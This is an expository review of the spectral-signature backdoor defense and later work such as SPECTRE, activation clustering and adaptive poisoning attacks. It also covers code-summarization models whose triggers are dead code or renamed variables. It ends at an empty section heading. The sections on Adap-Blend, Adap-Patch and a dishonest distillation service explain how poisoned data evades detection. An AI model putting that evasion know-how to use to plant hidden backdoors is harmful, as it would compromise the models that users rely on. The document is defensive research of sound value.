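# Brandon Tran's spectral-signature defense and its place in later backdoor research

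## The 2018 defense and the theorem behind it

The spectral-signature defense is meant to remove planted examples from the training data of an image classifier. A defender trains a network on the suspect data, examines the vectors from one of its inner layers, discards the examples that lie furthest out along one particular direction, and trains a new network on the rest. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) introduced the method and a theorem on when it must work. Jerry Li, then at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, had already co-written work in robust statistics, the study of estimates that remain reliable when part of the data is corrupt. Brandon Tran earned a doctorate in mathematics at MIT in 2020 under Aleksander Mądry, with the thesis *Building and using robust representations in image classification*.

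The defense is a response to backdoor attacks, which make a model behave normally except when its input contains a trigger, a pattern chosen by the attacker. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes an early example, a classifier of US street signs that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign when a special sticker is on it. In that paper, the attacker trains the model for the user and can change anything about the training. Tran and colleagues assume a weaker attacker. The user trains the model on data from an outside source, and the attacker can alter that data and knows the network's architecture and training algorithm, but can't interfere with the training itself. To succeed, the attacker must keep the model accurate on ordinary images and make it assign images with the trigger to a target class chosen in advance.

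Tran and colleagues illustrate this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 5,000 training images per class. The attacker takes pictures of planes, turns one pixel near the bottom right corner grey, labels the pictures "bird" and adds them to the training set. The grey pixel could pass for a bit of cloud. In another example, a brown pixel in the middle of a car, which could be dirt, makes the network classify the car as a cat. A network trained on such data classifies most planes with the grey pixel as birds. It still classifies 92 to 93% of ordinary test images correctly, as a network trained on clean data does, so a user who checks accuracy would not notice the attack.

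The doctored images are called poisoned examples, and their share is the poison fraction, ε. In their experiments, Tran and colleagues measure ε relative to the number of clean images in the target class, so 5% means 250 poisoned images alongside 5,000 clean ones, or about half a percent of the whole training set.

### The algorithm

A network turns an image into a label through a series of layers. Each layer's output is a vector of numbers, the image's representation at that layer. The defense uses one of the later layers:

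1. Train the network on the full training set, poison included.
2. For each class, collect the representations of all images with that label.
3. Compute the mean representation of the class and subtract it from every vector.
4. Stack the centered vectors into a matrix and find its top right singular vector, v. This is the direction in which the class spreads out most.
5. Score each image by the square of its projection onto v.
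6. Remove the highest-scoring images from the class, 1.5 times as many as the assumed maximum number of poisoned ones.
7. Train a new network from a random start on what remains.

The method doesn't depend on what the trigger looks like, and the defender doesn't need a separate set of trusted images. However, the defender must supply an upper bound on ε for step 6, because no step estimates it.

The defender doesn't know the target class either, so the published algorithm treats all classes alike. With a bound of 250 poisoned images, it removes 375 images from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in all, and at least 3,500 of those are clean. It removes just as many from a dataset with no poison. On CIFAR-10, this has little effect on accuracy. After removal and retraining, accuracy on ordinary test images stayed between 92.2 and 93.0% in the main results, compared with 92.67% for a network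 trained only on clean data.

### Lemma 3.1

The reason for looking along the direction of greatest spread comes from robust statistics. In *Robustness Meets Algorithms* (2021), Diakonikolas, Kamath, Li and colleagues explain that if a few corrupted points move the mean of a dataset a long way, many of them must lie very far from the mean in some direction. Those points add variance along that direction, and a singular value decomposition finds the directions of high variance.

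Tran and colleagues make this precise for a class that mixes two populations. Clean examples make up a share 1 − ε of the class and poisoned examples a share ε. (In the lemma, then, ε is a fraction of the mixed class, slightly different from the percentages in the experiments.) Let σ² be an upper bound on the variance of either population in any direction, and let Δ be the difference between the two means. Lemma 3.1 is the following statement:

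If ‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε, then the two populations are ε-spectrally separable.

Clean and poisoned examples are separable here if, along the top direction v, there is a threshold t such that less than a share ε of the clean examples lie further than t from the class mean and less than a share ε of the poisoned examples lie closer than t. This definition allows some clean examples to lie beyond t, possibly almost as many as there are poisoned ones, which is a reason to remove more than a share ε of the examples. The factor 1.5 in the algorithm is a practical choice and does not come from the proof.

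A shift in the mean enters the covariance because the covariance of the mixed class breaks up like this:

cov(class) = (1 − ε) · cov(clean) + ε · cov(poisoned) + ε(1 − ε) · ΔΔᵀ

Spread within the two populations contributes at most σ² of variance in any direction. The ΔΔᵀ term adds ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² along the line between the means, which is 5.4σ² when ε = 0.1 and the gap is the smallest the lemma permits. Directions at right angles to Δ have variance of at most σ², so the direction of greatest variance, v, must point partly along Δ. The proof shows that the angle between them is under about 35 degrees, so projecting onto v preserves most of the gap. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a share ε of each population lies more than σ/√ε from its own mean in any direction. If the two means are far enough apart compared with σ/√ε, a threshold between them therefore separates most of one population from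 most of the other.

Because ε is in the denominator, smaller attacks are harder to detect under the lemma, which requires the means to be further apart. They must be √60σ, or about 7.7σ, apart at ε = 0.1, and √600σ, or about 24.5σ, apart at ε = 0.01. Tran and colleagues call their constants somewhat arbitrary, so the 6 matters less than the scaling. If an attacker plants a tenth as many examples, the means must be more than three times as far apart for the lemma to apply.

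These figures also assume that the defender knows the populations exactly. For a finite sample, the constant rises from 6 to 10, and the class must contain on the order of d log n/ε examples, where d is the length of the representation and n is the size of the class. *SPECTRE*, a later defense by Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), used representations of 4,096 numbers on the same dataset, CIFAR-10. At that length, d/ε alone is about 41,000 when ε = 0.1, whereas a CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 clean images.

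The larger limitation is that the lemma assumes the gap between poisoned and clean examples, and its proof does not involve neural networks. Tran and colleagues observed this gap in trained networks. Their intuition is that the trigger alone predicts the label, so training strengthens the features that respond to it and moves the poisoned examples away from the clean ones.

Later theory lends the intuition some support. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) solves a model in which a single quadratic neuron separates two Gaussian clouds of points after an attacker has shifted and relabeled part of one cloud. The neuron's quadratic term is zero on clean data. With poisoned data it becomes nonzero and acts as a trigger detector, and it is stronger the better the neuron's feature direction lines up with the trigger. The main theorem for feature learning assumes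 the ideal direction instead of deriving it from training, although in gradient-descent runs the learned direction reached between 0.6 and 0.95 of the maximum overlap. These results don't give a lower bound on Δ in a deep network.

*FLARE* (2024), a study of how to purify poisoned datasets, provides some contrary evidence. It examined two attacks on CIFAR-10 layer by layer, BadNets and WaNet, the second of which uses a slight warping of the whole image as its trigger. Poisoned and clean examples did not consistently separate in any specific layer. This doesn't refute the 2018 observation, because the evidence consists of two-dimensional plots, which can hide a separation along a single direction. But it is a reason to check for the separation in each attack and each layer.

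### The experiments

Tran and colleagues ran most of their tests on a ResNet, a standard image network. They chose four pairs of source and target classes by hand and four at random. For each pair, they drew the trigger's shape (a pixel, an X or an L), position and color at random, and they added the two hand-made triggers described above. They reported results from the second-to-last residual unit, a block of layers near the output, because the method removed the most poisoned images there on average. A real defender could not choose a layer this way, because they would not know how many of the removed images were poisoned. This is less of a problem because the method also worked on many of the other late layers.

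The poisoned images changed the singular values of the centered representations as the lemma suggests. Adding poisoned plane images to the bird class raised the top singular value from 1,194 to 1,613. Adding poisoned car images to the cat class raised it from 1,017 to 1,884, while the second singular value rose only from 892 to 1,031.

The same statistics allow a rough check of whether the attacks met the lemma's condition. The planted planes moved the mean of the bird class by 6.19. If there were 500 planes among 5,500 images, as in the paper's accompanying plots, they lay on average 68 units from the clean birds. The clean birds had a standard deviation (σ) of about 17 in their widest direction, so the gap was roughly 4σ. The same calculation for the cats gives 5.6σ. Both are below the 8.1σ or so that Lemma 3.1 requires, yet the defense succeeded against attacks of this size. This does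 not contradict the lemma, because Chebyshev's inequality covers the worst-shaped distributions and real representations presumably have thinner tails. But it does mean that the theorem explains how the method can work without guaranteeing the results that Tran and colleagues obtained.

The following runs are selected from their main results. Success is the share of test images with the trigger that the network assigns to the target class, and the last column gives that share for a network trained on clean data.

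| Target class | Poisoned images added | Success before removal | Poisoned images left | Success after removal | Clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Bird | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Cat | 500 | 92.0% | 0 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Frog | 250 | 88.8% | 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Frog | 500 | 93.7% | 3 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
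| Horse | 250 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Horse | 500 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.2% | 0.8% |

In the weakest case, bird at 5%, the defense missed almost a quarter of the poisoned images but still disarmed the attack. The 57 that remained were too few to reinstall the backdoor. Hayase and colleagues later found that a one-pixel attack lost its effect at around 64 poisoned images. A defender only needs to remove enough poisoned images to get below the number at which the attack works.

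But this attack hardly counts as a backdoor by the paper's own standard. Tran and colleagues consider a backdoor installed when the attack succeeds at least about 90% of the time, and this one succeeded 74.2% of the time. They write in one place that 250 images are enough for their plane and car examples, and in another that 5% is too little.

Among the 5% runs in the table, those with less successful backdoors also tended to have more poisoned images left after filtering. The supplement has exceptions (one run at 87.8% left a single poisoned image), but the tendency makes sense because a trigger that the network has only partly learned should produce a smaller gap. An attacker who accepts a 75% success rate might therefore be harder to detect than one who wants every attempt to succeed.

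Tran and colleagues also ran the same computation on the raw pixels, but the signal was too weak, even without the random flips and shifts of the training images that would have moved the trigger around. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels and the trigger may change only one, whereas photographs in a class differ in brightness, background and pose across the whole frame, so the direction of greatest variance follows those ordinary differences. In the lemma's terms, σ is large and the trigger adds very little to Δ, and only training reverses this. Cruder measurements of the representations also failed. The lengths of the clean and poisoned vectors overlapped heavily, and projecting the vectors onto a random direction did not separate them.

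### The reviewers' objections

Two of the four NeurIPS reviewers of *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) thought its evidence was too limited. Reviewer 1 objected that it tested only one dataset and one architecture. The published version partly addresses this with a supplement of runs on VGG, another image network, but all the experiments still use CIFAR-10. The VGG runs use only 10% poison, because 5% was often too little to install a backdoor in that network. In the worst result, 23 of 500 poisoned images survived the defense, and the backdoor's success rate fell from 83.5% to 2.0%.

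Both reviewers also worried about natural subgroups. A class such as "mammals" contains bears, dogs and cats, and a method that looks for a subpopulation with a different mean might find one of those. In the paper's experiment on this, Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one class, "pets", then planted cars among the pets and, in separate runs, pets among the cars. The defense removed every poisoned image in all eight runs with pets as the target class. With cars as the target it left at most six, and attack success after retraining never rose above 0.3%.

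The covariance formula shows why merging cats and dogs was a real test. Two subgroups of equal size add a quarter of the squared distance between them to the variance, while poison at ε = 0.1 adds only 0.09 of its squared distance from the clean images. A gap between cats and dogs about 0.6 times as wide as the gap to the poison could therefore have determined the top direction and hidden the planted images. Evidently it did not. But training with one label for both animals does little to keep them apart, so the merged class may have been less divided than it sounds. The experiment also did not test a small subgroup of clean images, say 5% of a class, that sits far from the rest. The outlier score cannot distinguish such a group from poison, so the defense would delete it. Reviewer 1 had a related objection and remained unsatisfied after the rebuttal because there was no test with benign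 outliers or strongly multimodal classes.

Tran and colleagues did not try to build the requested adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defense. Their threat model assumes the attacker knows the architecture and the training algorithm, but no attacker in the experiments uses that knowledge to avoid leaving a signature. They argued instead that the signature is a barrier for attack designers, because an undetectable attack would have to prevent training from creating it. Reviewer 1 cited the omission in the final assessment, which put the paper "just below the threshold".

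## Tests against known attacks

Most tests in the years after 2018 used attacks not designed to evade the spectral-signature defense. These tests can't show how well the defense works against an attacker who knows about it, but they cover triggers, networks and kinds of data that the original experiments left out. Many also include activation clustering, another defense from 2018.

### Activation clustering

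Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, start from an intuition close to that of Tran and colleagues. A poisoned network gives a real speed limit sign and a stop sign with a sticker the same label, but for different reasons, and the difference should be visible in its inner layers. Their method has five steps:

1. Train the network on the suspect data.
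2. Record the last hidden layer's output for every training example, and group these vectors by label.
3. Reduce each vector to ten numbers with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions in the data.
4. Split each class in two with k-means, which places two centers so that the squared distances from the examples to their nearest center are as small as possible.
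5. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

The last step is necessary because k-means also splits clean classes in two. The defender can retrain the network without one of the clusters and then classify the images left out. The retrained network mostly gives clean images their existing label and poisoned images the label of the class they came from. Comparing cluster sizes takes less computation. Clean classes split between 50/50 and 70/30, while digit classes with 15% poison split 85/15. The defender can also use the silhouette score, a measure of how clearly two groups are separated, but its ranges overlapped, with clean classes scoring up to 0.11 and two poisoned classes scoring only 0.10 and 0.09. Chen and colleagues recommend the retraining test.

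The spectral-signature defense ranks the examples in a class along one direction and removes a fixed number of them, whether or not any are poisoned. Activation clustering works in ten dimensions, lets the data determine the size of the suspect group, and can mark a class as clean. With the retraining test, it doesn't need an upper bound on ε. But it requires the poisoned examples to form one of the two main groups in their class, which is unlikely in a small attack.

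In its first tests, on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 10% of each class poisoned, the method sorted 99.97% of images correctly, against 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. It made no errors on traffic signs or on movie reviews, where the trigger was a signature added to the end of positive reviews labeled "negative". In a harder version of the cats-and-dogs test, which merged 7s, 8s and 9s into one class and planted 4s, 5s and 6s among them, its accuracy was 99.9%. These attacks were large, though, with roughly 10 to 33% of a class poisoned.

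### Use as baselines

Later researchers used both methods as points of comparison. The spectral-signature defense did poorly in an early test against the attack in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2020), which uses poisoned images that have correct labels and don't contain the trigger. The attacker changes each pixel value in an image of the target class by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, until a network's representation of it resembles that of a source-class image with the trigger. A user then adapts a pretrained network to data that includes these images. Across ten pairs of classes from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the attack lowered accuracy on source images with the trigger from 98.7% to 43.7%.

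Saha and colleagues gave the defense the label of the poisoned class, which contained 800 clean images and 100 poisoned ones, and set it to flag 135 of them. In eight of the ten pairs, it flagged none of the poisoned images. In the other two, it flagged 55 and 8. Picking 135 images at random would catch 15 on average, so in most pairs the poisoned images must have been closer to the class mean, along the direction examined, than many clean images were.

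In this test, unlike in the 2018 setting, the user trained only the network's last layer and left the others frozen. Tran and colleagues attribute the signature to training, which strengthens the features that respond to the trigger, and this can't happen in frozen layers. The result is therefore more a warning about lightly adapted networks, which are common in practice, than a refutation of the original observation.

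Researchers have since applied the defense to models of source code. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier studies often found it better than activation clustering for these models, but that those studies reused standard settings without checking them. The standard version for code scores examples along ten directions instead of one. Le and colleagues tested it on models that write short descriptions of Python functions. Their triggers were dead code or renamed variables, which don't change what a function does, and the attacker wanted the model to describe any function containing the trigger with one fixed sentence.

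When 1% of the whole training set was poisoned, the defense's standard settings stopped all three types of trigger. At 5% and 10%, fixed triggers and triggers drawn at random from a grammar still worked at least 98% of the time. Lemma 3.1 would suggest the reverse, since a larger attack should leave a stronger trace. Le and colleagues tried 28 settings for each attack and found better ones in five of nine scenarios. The largest gain was for grammar-based triggers at 5%, where attack success fell from 100% to 4.3%, but at 10% even the best setting left it at 99.0%.

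A defender could not reproduce that search, because it ranks settings by how often the attacker's trigger succeeds. The study's suggested shortcut is to use the share of the remaining data that is clean, which correlated with the defense's success much more strongly than the share of poison removed did (rank correlations of 0.76 and 0.31). But computing either share requires already knowing which examples are poisoned.

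### Why the top direction can be the wrong one

In *SPECTRE*, Hayase and colleagues attribute many failures of the 2018 method to its use of the direction of greatest variation. Poisoned images may differ from clean ones along a direction in which clean images vary little, and the direction of greatest variation then reflects ordinary differences between images rather than the poisoning.

A made-up class with two directions, A and B, shows how the defense can fail. The clean representations have variance 100 along A and 1 along B. Poisoned examples make up 5% of the class and have the same spread, but their mean is shifted by 6, or six standard deviations, along B. By the covariance formula behind Lemma 3.1, the shift adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 36 = 1.71 to the variance along B, raising it to 2.71. The variance along A is still 100, so A remains the top direction. Clean and poisoned examples look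 alike along A, so removing the highest scorers there is no better than removing examples at random.

K-means clustering without rescaling fails in the same way. It cuts the class in half along A because, if the data are Gaussian, that reduces the average squared distance to a cluster center by about 64, while separating the poison from the rest reduces it by only 1.71.

Whitening fixes this by rescaling the data so that the clean part varies equally in every direction. Dividing the coordinates along A by 10 leaves a variance of 1 along A and 2.71 along B, so B becomes the top direction.

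However, the defender doesn't know the clean covariance and can't use the ordinary sample covariance instead. That covariance includes the poison, so whitening with it divides the variance along B by 2.71 as well. Both directions then have variance 1, so neither stands out. This happens with any dataset, because whitening data by its own covariance equalizes the variance in every direction.

The lengths of the vectors still partly distinguish the poisoned examples from the clean ones. In the example, the poisoned mean is still about 3.5 rescaled standard deviations from the class mean, which would be enough to find the poisoned examples in two dimensions. With 58 more directions in which the two groups are alike, the poisoned examples' squared lengths exceed the clean ones' by only about one standard deviation, compared with more than three after whitening by the clean covariance.

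### How SPECTRE works

SPECTRE therefore estimates the clean mean and covariance from the contaminated data. For the class under suspicion, it does the following:

1. Center the representations and project them onto their top k singular vectors.
2. Estimate the mean μ̂ and covariance Σ̂ of the clean part with a robust estimator.
3. Whiten every projected vector h: h̃ = Σ̂^(−1/2)(h − μ̂).
4. Give each example a quantum entropy (QUE) score.
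5. Remove the highest-scoring examples and retrain, as in the 2018 method.

The estimator in step 2 comes from Diakonikolas and colleagues. It compares the data with a Gaussian, discards points that make some quadratic function of the data vary more than a Gaussian would allow, and repeats this until the excess is gone. Its guarantee requires Gaussian clean data and on the order of d²/ε² examples in d dimensions, far more than a CIFAR-10 class contains for the full representations. The projection in step 1 makes the estimate workable, but the guarantee still doesn't apply, because even with k = 20 and ε = 0.05 it would require on the order of 160,000 examples.

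The QUE score of example i is

τᵢ = h̃ᵢᵀ Q h̃ᵢ / Tr(Q), with Q = exp( α(Σ̃ − I) / (‖Σ̃‖ − 1) )

Here Σ̃ is the average of h̃h̃ᵀ over the whole class, poison included, ‖Σ̃‖ is its largest eigenvalue, I is the identity matrix, exp is the matrix exponential, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries. The name refers to an entropy penalty in the optimization problem that Q solves, not to quantum computers. If the whitening worked, clean examples have variance 1 in every direction, so Σ̃ − I measures the excess variance in each direction. With α = 0, Q is the identity and the score is the squared length of h̃ divided by k, so all directions count equally. As α goes to infinity, only the top direction counts, and the score becomes the squared projection from 2018, applied to whitened data. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4 throughout. In the example with A and B, this gives B e⁴ (about 55) times the weight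 of A.

Scoring by squared length and scoring along the top direction can each fail. In an attack with 500 single-pixel poisons, the poisoned vectors spread out so much that the top direction lay 35.7 degrees off the line between the means. Scoring along that direction missed 118 poisons, while squared length missed 3. In a weak attack with 62 poisoned images and three different pixels, squared length missed 22 and the top direction missed 5. A compromise between the two methods, α = 4, missed none in the first attack and 5 in the second.

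If k is too small, the projection may discard the direction that separates the poison, and if it is too large, it includes directions where the clean data are far from Gaussian. For each k, SPECTRE removes the suspected examples, computes the covariance of the rest, and uses it to whiten the entire class. It then keeps the k with the highest mean QUE score. The reasoning is that poison stands out most when the covariance excludes it. Choosing k this way removed 98.2% of the poison on average, compared with 76.5% for a fixed k of 20 and 86.8% for 100.

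To find the target class, SPECTRE repeats the calculation for every class and picks the class with the highest score. It picked correctly for every attack with a success rate above 33%. The defender then removes images from one class instead of all ten. But the rule always picks exactly one class, even when the dataset is clean or the attacker has several targets.

### SPECTRE's results

The main experiments use CIFAR-10, with pictures of trucks planted in the deer class. Hayase and colleagues measured the poison fraction as Tran and colleagues did, so 250 images are again 5%. Besides single-pixel triggers, they tested triggers made of two or three pixels, where each poisoned training image contains only one of the pixels and the attacker shows all of them together at test time. They also tested a faint periodic pattern over the whole image. The table lists the number of poisoned images each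 defense removed, followed by attack success after retraining.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | Success without defense | Spectral signatures | Clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 471; 0.4% | 375; 82.0% | 500; 0.0% |
| One pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 103; 88.0% | 54; 90.4% | 249; 0.1% |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 0; 83.4% | 11; 84.2% | 122; 0.0% |
| Two pixels | 500 | 98.7% | 172; 91.4% | 186; 90.1% | 495; 0.0% |
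| Periodic pattern | 250 | 96.1% | 2; 96.8% | 40; 93.3% | 249; 0.1% |

With 125 single-pixel poisons, the spectral-signature defense removed only clean images, and the attack worked better afterwards. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the increase may be due to chance.

The clustering column tests a modified version of the original method. An oracle identified the cluster with more poison, which helped the algorithm. But Hayase and colleagues reduced the dimensions with principal component analysis, which Chen and colleagues had found less effective than independent component analysis.

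Hayase and colleagues switched off parts of SPECTRE in an ablation, and the results support the argument about whitening. With 250 single-pixel poisons, SPECTRE caught 131 without whitening, 203 when whitening with the ordinary covariance and 249 with the robust one. With 125 poisons, it caught 51 using the ordinary covariance and nearly all using the robust one. The ordinary covariance therefore hides the poison only partly, as expected from the surviving difference in length. Sometimes whitening with the ordinary covariance is worse than not whitening at all. Against 500 images with a two-part periodic trigger, it caught 407, compared with 457 without whitening.

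SPECTRE failed on some other pairs of classes. With three-part pixel triggers and 125 poisoned images, it removed none of the deer planted among cars and only one of the dogs planted among cats. With 500 airplane images planted among trucks, it removed 374, but the attack still succeeded 57.6% of the time. Hayase and colleagues suspect that in such cases the network merges clean and poisoned representations before the layer they examined. Against single-pixel triggers, SPECTRE removed at least 94% of the poisoned images for every pair.

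The 88.0% for the spectral-signature defense is far from the results of Tran and colleagues with the same number of poisoned images. There, the defense disarmed every such attack and left at most 57 poisoned images, compared with 147 here. The experiments differ in several ways:

- None of the eight label pairs from 2018 is truck to deer.
- Tran and colleagues varied the trigger's shape, position and color, while Hayase and colleagues used one fixed pixel in all their single-pixel runs.
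- The 2021 comparison removes images only from the target class, not from all ten.
- Hayase and colleagues adapted a public implementation of the network to match the original.

Ship to frog is the only pair in both papers. With 500 poisoned images, the results agree, as the defense missed 9 in the later experiment and 3 or fewer in the earlier one. Hayase and colleagues did not test that pair with 250 poisoned images.

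### Analysis and tests in federated learning

Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022) gave a theoretical argument for robust whitening in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*. In federated learning, a server trains a model on data that many clients keep to themselves. The argument assumes that clean and poisoned representations are both Gaussian and that the poison has less variance than the clean data in every direction after whitening. Let α now stand for the poisoned share, and let ρ be the distance between the two means after whitening by the clean covariance. If ρ exceeds a constant times √(log(1/α) + ξ), where ξ < 1 bounds the poison's whitened variance, SPECTRE's filter reduces the poisoned share from α to at most a constant times αᵐ, with probability 9/10. The constants depend on m, which can be any positive whole number.

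This condition is easier to meet than the one in Lemma 3.1, which compares the gap with the largest variance in any direction. The new condition compares the gap with the clean data's spread along the gap. In the example with A and B, the lemma would require a gap of about 110, and the actual gap is 6. Going from 10% poison to 1% also raises the required gap by a factor of at most 1.4, compared with 3.2 under the lemma. However, the theorem needs on the order of d²/α³ samples, which is already 3.2 million at 20 dimensions and 5% poison, so its guarantee doesn't cover the experiments either.

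Wang and colleagues also found that the few poisoned contributions that slip through filtering in each round of federated training add up. With 15% of clients malicious, a version of SPECTRE that filters clients by their average representations ended with attack success rates of 99.0% on handwritten digits and 75.8% on CIFAR-10. Reducing the poisoned contributions in a single round below the number an attack needs is therefore not enough. Wang and colleagues' own system adds a second model, trained on filtered data and stopped early, which makes the final decision whenever the main model predicts the target class. It reduced the two rates to 0.7% and 1.4%.

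### Distilled datasets

SPECTRE was also unreliable on distilled datasets, which compress a large training set into a few synthetic images per class. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) consider a dishonest company that offers this compression as a service and repeatedly adjusts its trigger during distillation. They tested 16 combinations of dataset, network and distillation method, with equal numbers of clean and poisoned images in the target class. SPECTRE's detection accuracy ranged from 20% to 100%, and in eight combinations it was no better than the 50% expected from guessing. The spectral-signature scores were even less useful, with poisoned images scoring lower on average than clean ones in 11 of the 16 combinations.

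Neither method's theory covers this case. Lemma 3.1 requires the poison to be less than half of the class, and a robust estimator needs a clean majority to distinguish clean data from poisoned data. Liu and colleagues also had only about ten synthetic images per class in their standard setup, far too few to estimate a covariance in more than a few dimensions.

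## Tests against attackers who know the defense, and limits in theory

Tran and colleagues described spectral signatures as "a certain barrier" to undetectable backdoor attacks, because such an attack would have to keep training from producing a signature. Tests on existing attacks provide little evidence about this claim, since few of those attackers were trying to avoid leaving one.

Some later attackers tried to evade the defense, but they controlled training, so they could add a term to the objective that penalizes any difference between poisoned and clean representations. The claim in the 2018 paper is about a weaker attacker, who only supplies data.

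### Latent separability

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) studied this weaker attacker in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*. Latent separability is their name for the assumption that poisoned and clean examples of the target class form separate clusters in the network's representations, while every other class forms only one. The spectral-signature defense, activation clustering and SPECTRE all depend on some version of it.

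Qi and colleagues designed two adaptive attacks, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, that keep the network from relying on the trigger alone. They compared these with six existing attacks on CIFAR-10: BadNets; Blend, which lays a faint picture over the whole image; ISSBA and Dynamic, whose triggers vary from image to image; a clean-label attack, in which poisoned images keep their correct labels; and TaCT, which works only on images from chosen classes. Each attack had 150 poisoned examples in the target class, equal to 3% of the number of clean images in that class and 0.3% of the whole training set.

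The table lists the share of these examples that each defense removed, followed by attack success after retraining. All figures are averages of three runs.

| Attack | Success without defense | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.9% | 98.0%; 1.3% | 100.0%; 1.1% | 100.0%; 0.8% |
| Blend | 89.0% | 53.8%; 58.6% | 0.0%; 87.8% | 96.4%; 5.7% |
| ISSBA | 95.3% | 63.5%; 1.1% | 0.0%; 95.3% | 100.0%; 1.0% |
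| Dynamic | 97.5% | 87.8%; 72.4% | 30.6%; 69.7% | 99.8%; 7.7% |
| Clean-label | 93.6% | 94.4%; 40.8% | 33.3%; 62.2% | 100.0%; 1.6% |
| TaCT | 96.5% | 62.9%; 96.4% | 33.1%; 65.2% | 100.0%; 1.7% |
| Adap-Blend | 76.5% | 13.3%; 62.0% | 0.0%; 76.0% | 6.9%; 69.0% |
| Adap-Patch | 97.5% | 10.0%; 93.1% | 0.0%; 97.5% | 0.0%; 94.8% |

SPECTRE removed at least 96.4% of the poison in every existing attack but almost none in the adaptive ones. The spectral-signature defense removed between 53.8% and 98.0% of the poison in the existing attacks, and 13.3% and 10.0% in the adaptive ones. It also discarded about 4.5% of the clean images, so against the adaptive attacks it removed only two or three times as much poison as random removal would have.

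Activation clustering did poorly even on existing attacks, as expected when so little of a class is poisoned. Its three results near 33% probably mean that it found nearly all the poison in one run and none in the other two. The success rates after retraining are consistent with this. For the clean-label attack, the rate fell from 93.6% to 62.2%, which is almost exactly two thirds of the original.

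When Qi and colleagues reduced the ordinary Blend attack to 50 poisoned images, SPECTRE still removed 84.0% of them, and attack success fell from 69.7% to 8.7%. The small number of poisoned images therefore does not explain why the adaptive attacks escaped SPECTRE.

In exchange for evading detection, Adap-Blend succeeds less often than Blend, and its success rate drops as low as 56.5% in versions that hide the poison more thoroughly. Both adaptive attacks also become much easier to detect as the number of poisoned examples grows towards 1,000. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the network inevitably learning a strong response to a pattern it sees so often.

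Some separation also remains at 150 examples. Qi and colleagues used labels marking which examples were poisoned to fit the flat boundary that best divides poisoned from clean representations. The two groups lay much closer together than in ordinary attacks, but their distributions still differed. A defender doesn't have these labels and so can't fit this boundary, but the attacks don't rule out that training creates a signature. Qi and colleagues leave open whether an attacker can make the groups fully indistinguishable by poisoning data alone. The 2018 barrier to perfect concealment therefore still stands, but an attacker doesn't need perfect concealment, since Adap-Patch succeeded more than 90% of the time after each of these defenses.

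### Evasion and remaining traces

Adap-Patch looks less dependable outside CIFAR-10. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) measured the traces of ten attacks on four image datasets. With 0.3% of the whole training set poisoned, Adap-Patch succeeded 92.2% of the time on CIFAR-10 but only 3.0% on CIFAR-100, 0.3% on Tiny-ImageNet and 0.6% on Imagenette. BadNets succeeded at least 86.7% of the time on all four at the same fraction. Adding more poison did not reliably improve Adap-Patch. At 5%, its success rate ranged from 20.2% to 66.7%, and on CIFAR-10 it was far lower than at 0.3%.

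Adap-Blend remained more effective, with success rates between 54.4% and 87.9% at the lower poison fraction. Each figure comes from one training run, and an attacker might do better by tuning the attack to the dataset. Even so, Adap-Patch has so far shown near-perfect evasion in only a few settings.

These failures also make stealth harder to measure, because a backdoor the network never learned leaves little to detect. Tajalli and colleagues therefore repeated their rankings without the weak attacks. Adap-Patch still left the smallest trace in the representations, but only two of its eight configurations had a success rate of at least 60%, and only one reached 80%.

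In that one configuration, on CIFAR-10, the result for Adap-Patch depended heavily on the measure used. Its silhouette score was 0.05, compared with 0.36 for BadNets, so the poisoned training images hardly formed a cluster. A second measure compares how clean and triggered test images are distributed along the directions that best separate them. Adap-Patch scored 1.91, not far below BadNets at 2.54 and above WaNet, the image-warping attack, at 1.62. A third measure estimates how strongly the network's most sensitive channel can affect its output. Adap-Patch scored 9.91, compared with 7.99 for BadNets and 6.09 for a clean network.

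The last comparison is shaky, since this measure typically varies by about 17% when the same attack is rerun with a different random seed. The second measure requires the trigger, which a defender doesn't have. But together the measures suggest that an attack can defeat clustering and still change the network in ways that other methods could find.

Tajalli and colleagues also ran ten defenses, including SPECTRE and the spectral-signature defense, on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette to test whether attacks with smaller traces are harder to stop. Weak attacks leave small traces but are also easy to stop, which would make a simple comparison misleading. They therefore adjusted both the traces and the defense results for the dataset and for how well each attack worked before any defense was applied, then computed rank correlations between the adjusted values.

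Detectors that examine representations did worse against attacks that left small traces there, while the results of methods that prune or repair the network were more closely associated with traces in its weights. No single measurement predicted the results of all the defenses.

This is why they warn that evading a defense does not show that no trace exists. A defense checks for one kind of evidence with one threshold, and it can fail because the evidence is somewhere else or the threshold is badly set. The warning also applies to Qi and colleagues' comparison, because all the defenses they tested check for clusters in representations. The fact that they all failed is therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to several independent ones.

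### Triggers as ordinary features

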